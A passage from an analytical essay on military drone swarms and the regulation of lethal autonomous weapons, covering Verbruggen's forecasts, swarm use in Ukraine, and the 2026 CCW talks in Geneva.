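Emergence is the main attraction of swarms, because it lets simple machines accomplish complex tasks together. It also makes swarms hard to test. Engineers can check that each drone follows its program, but this does not show that the group will behave as intended, since the group's behaviour comes from interactions between drones. Mathematical models of the whole group often fail in practice because signals arrive out of order, no drone has complete information, and programmers add some randomness so that the drones do not all act the same way at once.

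Some researchers Verbruggen cited thought even aborting a mission might be difficult once an emergent swarm began to behave dangerously. Two such swarms meeting in battle would be harder still to predict. She did not think verification was impossible in principle, and wrote that researchers might yet find a way to do it.

Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, is more pessimistic. In his view, a robot swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their advantages, because both come from the same unpredictability. He describes how military thinkers have responded by accepting looser, less direct command to try to limit the risks without losing the advantages. If he is right, better testing would help less than Verbruggen hoped, because a fully predictable swarm would lose much of its usefulness.

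### The consequences, and her advice to the EU

Strategically, Verbruggen was concerned that a swarm might not do what its commander wants. Opponents would understand it even less than its operator does, and might be unable to tell whether it is armed. An unarmed swarm that drifts into foreign airspace could look like an attack and lead to a real one.

The first legal problem with swarms is precaution. A pilot can look at a target again just before firing, but a swarm's operator may have only a delayed picture from cheap sensors. If the swarm decides for itself how to carry out a mission, nobody can guarantee that its method will be lawful. Drones that crash with explosives on board may also kill civilians later, as unexploded cluster munitions do.

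Verbruggen saw the same ethical problems in swarms that she later raised about LAWS in general. Operators may feel less responsible, and it may be unfair to blame them. Swarms make both problems worse because one person supervises many connected machines and cannot fully control them. She insisted that people must still be accountable, but left this dilemma unresolved.

EU diplomats discussed limits on LAWS in Geneva while EU defence programmes funded swarm research. The EU excluded LAWS from funding and had not commissioned armed swarms. But its largest early defence project, Ocean2020, received €35 million of a €90 million budget, partly to make swarms more autonomous. The project's ethics page covered privacy and human rights during the research, but not how navies might use the results. Human control was a major theme in one project Verbruggen examined, ASIMUT, and apparently a minor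 one in another, EuroSWARM.

She advised EU diplomats to bring engineers and soldiers to Geneva to explain how swarms work. She said delegates should not judge a swarm by the standards for munitions, because a swarm can do far more after launch, so people need some control during the mission. She said they should also distinguish a person's control over the swarm from the autonomy of each unit within it, because a single scale of autonomy would mix up the two.

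She recommended that the EU's new defence department make human control a central part of swarm research. Engineers could develop clearer displays, more realistic tests and software that simulates the effect of a command before the operator sends it. She also wanted the department to clarify who carries out Article 36 reviews in joint projects. The advice was practical and would cost fairly little to follow. Its weakness, which she identified herself, was that the department would sit under the commissioner for the internal market, who might care more about supporting the arms industry than about restraining it.

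### Networks as well as single weapons

Verbruggen's *Drone swarms* (2021) took the argument to a wider audience in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She wrote that no swarms had been used in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, although journalists had reported them. The drones there, she explained, flew programmed routes or were piloted remotely, and did not coordinate with each other. To show how immature the technology was, she cited a December 2020 test in which the US military's Golden Horde programme tried out a playbook with just two weapons, and they bombed the wrong target.

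At the end of the essay, Verbruggen suggested that "maybe" arms controllers should think in terms of networks, as armed forces learned to do long ago. Most arms control treaties deal with individual weapons, but the harm from a swarm comes from how its units act together.

Her proposal is more convincing about the gap in existing treaties than about how to fill it, because she did not say what a treaty about networks would contain. Such a treaty might limit how many armed drones one person may direct, or require that an operator can always recall them. Inspectors would struggle to check either rule, because the same drones can fly separately one day and as a swarm the next.

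### Her forecasts and the war in Ukraine

In 2019 Verbruggen wrote that operational military swarms were "still a few decades away". In 2021 she wrote that none had yet appeared in battle and that readers should not expect one soon. Whether the war in Ukraine has proved her wrong depends on what counts as a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of the word for large Russian attacks with Shahed drones, and Verbruggen would not have called an attack a swarm just because it involved many drones.

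Some real advances also do not meet her definition of a swarm. *Multi-drone control*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in November 2026, described a system for cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes over manually for the last few minutes. The system helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. But because a central program plans the routes and a person steers individual drones, it is closer to what she called a multi-robot system.

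Software from a company called Swarmer is a better candidate. The Wall Street Journal reported on it in September 2025, and Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces part of the story. In a common mission, one drone looks for a Russian trench and maps a route for two others that carry small bombs. The drones then determine which of them attacks and when. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the same reporting, that choice depends on their distance from the target, remaining battery power and bombs. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times.

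These drones are a swarm by Verbruggen's definition because they coordinate, share a goal and adapt to events, while the operator directs them as a group. DroneXL (2025) reported that Ukrainian forces had by then been using the software for over a year, at first to lay mines. Verbruggen had expected swarms to take a "few decades", but they took about five years.

Her forecast can be partly defended. The officer usually flew three drones and knew of others who had flown eight, but a definition she quoted in 2019 refers to a "large group". In 2021 she also denied that an American test with more than 100 Perdix micro-drones had used a fully developed swarm, although she wrote that the drones made decisions without human help. She may have applied a stricter standard than the one she wrote down. In November 2026, LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* still described swarming as the next step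 for drones. None of these reports describes the large emergent swarms that worried her most. But she did not limit her forecast to them, and on a plain reading it was wrong.

Verbruggen's account of the technical obstacles was more accurate than her timetable. Swarmer's operators can transmit to the drones only once a minute, a precaution against enemy interference. If that limit also applies to an order to abort, the order may come too late. The software should manage up to 690 drones, but the company had tested it with only 25. Ukraine seems to have made swarms practical largely by keeping them small. With three drones, an operator can still follow what each one is doing. A typical crew also includes a planner and a navigator, so there are as many people as drones.

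People apparently still order the strikes. Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. They help develop Swarmer's systems, so they have an interest in presenting them this way. They also report that the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but don't say how many involved several drones acting together.

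In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones in an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. Ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which they were to attack any target they found in a chosen area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

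The evidence is thin because the reports all rely on Kokhanovskyy. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) adds that the test was a one-off, and that a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

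The Asser Institute calls the ten drones a swarm, but the reports do not describe any coordination between them. If each drone searched on its own, they were autonomous weapons but not a swarm. Swarmer's drones do form a swarm, but an operator still orders the attack. Swarmer's software runs on many kinds of drone, so a treaty that listed dangerous models would not address what makes them a swarm, as Verbruggen's argument about networks implies. A treaty that covered only networks could leave out the drones at Bakhmut, because they may not have been coordinated.

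## Ban, human control, legal review or soft law, 2020 to the 2026 talks

Verbruggen's fullest known discussion of how to regulate LAWS is *Where to draw the line?*, a short article she wrote in December 2020. She described four options: a ban, a duty to maintain meaningful human control, better enforcement of existing law through weapons reviews, and soft law (commitments that do not legally bind states). By September 2026 diplomats in Geneva had agreed on a text that drew on all four, but in November they could not agree to start negotiating a treaty based on it.

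### The options and the concerns behind them

Verbruggen had legal, ethical, political and safety concerns about LAWS, though she also saw an ethical case for weapons that protect soldiers.

A ban would address more of these concerns than any other option, because it would prevent LAWS from causing accidents or making going to war look easier. It would also remove any protection LAWS offer soldiers. Verbruggen thought the main difficulty with a ban was the lack of a definition of LAWS.

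Requiring human control would most directly address her ethical worries about dignity and responsibility, if states could agree on how much control is enough. It would do less to prevent wars, because remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger and would usually comply with the rule.

### Reviewing weapons before armies use them

The third option starts from a duty that many states already have. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (Verbruggen's article places this duty in Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, but that is a slip.)

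Suppose an army wants to buy a munition that searches for tanks. The reviewers would ask how often it mistakes a bus for a tank, and what it does when smoke or snow interferes with its sensors. They could reject it, or approve it only for open country with few civilians. Mexico's delegate made a similar case for reviews in September 2026, calling them necessary to identify in advance the conditions under which a weapon would be lawful, according to a UN transcript.

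Reviews avoid the argument over definitions because they apply to every new weapon. Verbruggen thought they could help stop states from fielding weapons that cannot comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. But more than 170 states have joined the protocol, and only about 20 were known in 2020 to have review procedures. Better enforcement would therefore have to start with persuading most governments to conduct reviews at all.

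Legal review has other weaknesses that her short article did not cover. A government reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not joined Protocol I, although a state outside it can still conduct reviews under its own policy. According to the UN transcript, Turkey told the GGE in September 2026 that it would review weapons in accordance with its own obligations. It did not accept that the group's wording reflected customary law binding on all states.

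Software updates are a further problem because they can change what a weapon recognises as a target after the review is over. A draft that the GGE discussed in 2026 included a request for states to review any modification that significantly affected targeting, but the group left this out of its final report. France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to conduct them.

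Even a thorough review would leave part of Verbruggen's legal concern unresolved. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on who is nearby at the time, which reviewers cannot know years earlier. They can restrict where an army uses the weapon, but someone still has to make that judgment for each attack.

Experts disagreed about whether existing law was enough. *Governing autonomous weapon systems* (2021), from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, drew on a workshop with about twenty legal, military, political and technology experts. It concluded that states should clarify how existing law applies to these weapons instead of creating new rules. *Handle With Care* (2022), a Harvard paper, argued that the laws of war are not enough. One common reason for wanting new rules is that the laws of war place duties on states and people, so it may be unclear who is responsible when a machine has selected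 the target.

### What soft law can do

Verbruggen gave codes of conduct and political declarations as examples of soft law. She thought these could have a strong normative effect even though nobody could enforce them. She didn't explain how, but governments can write such commitments into military manuals and training, and a government that breaks a public promise may have to justify itself to its allies. Soft law also suits undecided governments, which can sign before they know how useful LAWS will be to them.

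Governments have since tried this option outside the CCW. In 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). SIPRI reports that participants discussed autonomous weapons at length. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. China endorsed the first summit's declaration but abstained in Seoul. At the next summit, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed.

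The decline may be partly due to the text, which was meant to put the earlier ideas into practice and so may have required more of its signatories. Still, the decline suggests that making rules voluntary does not remove the political disagreement.

### Military value and cheating

The first obstacle to regulation Verbruggen named was that governments expected AI to be very useful in war, and many had already invested in it. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, agrees that its military value makes regulation difficult, but argues that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the benefits and that states need a binding duty to keep humans in control.

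Governments were also divided internally, and the CCW was short of money and could act only by consensus. These problems could delay any of the four options. Cheating is mainly a problem for a ban or a strict duty of human control, since a state gains most by breaking a rule that others obey.

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a launcher, but a drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't. The difference may be a software setting, and an army could show inspectors one version of the software and install another after they leave. Access to the code would not fully solve this, because machine-learning systems are hard to test even for their makers. Governments are also unlikely to grant access. Turkey said in September 2026 that nothing in the GGE's report required states to share source code or training data.

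This is a serious objection to a treaty that depends on inspections, but many rules of war do not depend on them. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, has no inspection system. A rule that a rival might secretly break can still influence what most armies buy, how they train and what their lawyers approve. Such a rule is less reassuring to a government that expects to lose a battle if its enemy cheats.

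### When to regulate

In her 2021 essay on swarms, Verbruggen described the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a new technology are hard to predict until people use it widely, but by then it is entrenched and harder to regulate. She had raised the same problem in 2020, when she asked whether states should wait and see how AI developed, or whether it would then be too late to regulate it.

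She added that governments may postpone a decision until they know whether a technology will help or harm them. This explains a lot of the delay, but uncertainty can also favour early rules, because a state that doesn't know whether it will be ahead or behind has a reason to accept limits on everyone. Verbruggen pointed out that armed forces, by contrast, were already developing defences against swarms when arms controllers had barely begun to think about them.

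An article published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) argued that a ban has the best chance when the manufacture and use of a weapon seem imminent, because few governments see any urgency before then. Campaigners can then use the fear of rapid proliferation to win support. It also argued that a ban would help stigmatise the weapons even if the United States and Russia refused to join.

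Verbruggen did not say when the right moment would be or endorse any of her four options. She ended the 2020 article with the words "Time to move forward". She was optimistic partly because all the CCW's members seriously wanted to prove that the convention was still relevant.

### From principles to a draft, 2017–2025

The GGE first met in 2017, and its main early product was eleven guiding principles, which it agreed on in 2019. In them, the group affirmed that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The principles were soft law, and general enough that states for and against a ban could accept them.

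At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, where the parties took stock of the whole convention, they could not agree on binding rules. In 2023, they gave the GGE the more concrete task of formulating by consensus a "set of elements of an instrument". The mandate did not prejudge the instrument's nature, so members could work on the text without first deciding whether it would be binding.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. The GGE met for ten days a year, but the annual meeting of the parties achieved little. In 2025 that meeting shrank from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

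Support for a treaty still grew. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said so, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

### What the draft combined

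GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, contained something from each of Verbruggen's options:

| Her option | What the draft contained |
|---|---|
| Ban | A prohibition on using LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with a list of measures |
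| Legal review | Reviews of new weapons and of significant modifications, with voluntary exchanges between states |
| Soft law | Many provisions saying what states "should" do, and no decision on whether the text would be binding |

The prohibition was narrow, because IHL already forbids weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The section on human control was more substantial. States were to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and ensure that the weapon could not significantly change its mission without human intervention, for example by learning during the operation. They also had to be able to deactivate the weapon in time or build in a mechanism to disable it.

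A commander could therefore send a munition to search a defined area for enemy radars for two hours, and nobody would have to approve the strike itself. Verbruggen had left open whether human control means that people make every decision, and in the draft it did not.

This disappointed campaigners. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack human control. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots called for the legal reviews and related measures to become binding obligations.

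By September the campaigners' priority was to preserve the existing draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to adopt it as it stood or in a stronger form. The organization still wanted a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that for later negotiations.

### The September 2026 agreement

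On 4 September, the last day of the session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that it was uncertain whether the group would agree on anything. In den Bosch stopped the clock and called delegates back for the evening, and they adopted a report by consensus.

They had even agreed on a working description of LAWS. According to the transcript, the chair explained that it depended on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covered a weapon that chose its own targets within a category such as tanks, but the chair treated a case where people had picked out a particular enemy formation as different. On this reading, the description would cover the British Brimstone missile when it searches an area for armoured vehicles, which the 2017 survey had treated as debatable. Turkey noted that the description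 was open to change, so it does not settle what a treaty would cover.

The group weakened the text to reach agreement. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. France regretted the absence of limits on a weapon's ability to alter its own mission and of technical details on testing. Italy described human control as something people could exercise "directly or indirectly", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

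At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that LAWS could significantly reduce the harm of war. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form. India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different security conditions. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, and wanted states to share their practices voluntarily.

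The claim about reducing harm is not a strong argument against binding rules on control. If control helps armies comply with the law, as Russia said, a common minimum level of control need not prevent them from using more accurate weapons. The claim still deserves to be taken seriously, because Verbruggen had accepted that machines might one day identify targets more accurately than people.

Austria argued that without clear law, countries would develop different interpretations and weaken IHL. It also thought another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. The ICRC's main argument was ethical. One of its legal advisers, Georgia Hinds, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that algorithms should not determine life-and-death decisions. She said better technology could not fix this, and on that view Russia's claim about accuracy would not matter even if it were true.

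### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states begin negotiations. Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted support for a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

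In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described how the proposal changed during the last night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of Russia's objections is partly second-hand. The majority first gave up the word "protocol", which would have implied a binding text, for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Russia reportedly still rejected "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

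States have until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and they have not decided whether it will be binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

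Governments still wanted to keep the CCW relevant, a desire that had encouraged Verbruggen in 2020. Russia, the United States, Britain, India and South Korea had praised the convention in September as the right place for the talks. But governments can satisfy that desire by agreeing to keep talking, so it turned out to be a weak reason to expect rules.

The timing was close to what the 2019 ICRC article had recommended. According to activists, drones that strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used. As the article predicted, many governments came to support a treaty. The article had also allowed for the possibility that the United States and Russia would refuse, but in a body that works by consensus, either country could block the others.

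Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. South Korea, India and South Africa had warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty could contain stricter rules, but the countries whose weapons cause the most concern would probably not join. The treaty would have to rely on stigma to influence them, and stigma can weaken when governments feel threatened. In 2025, for example, five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.
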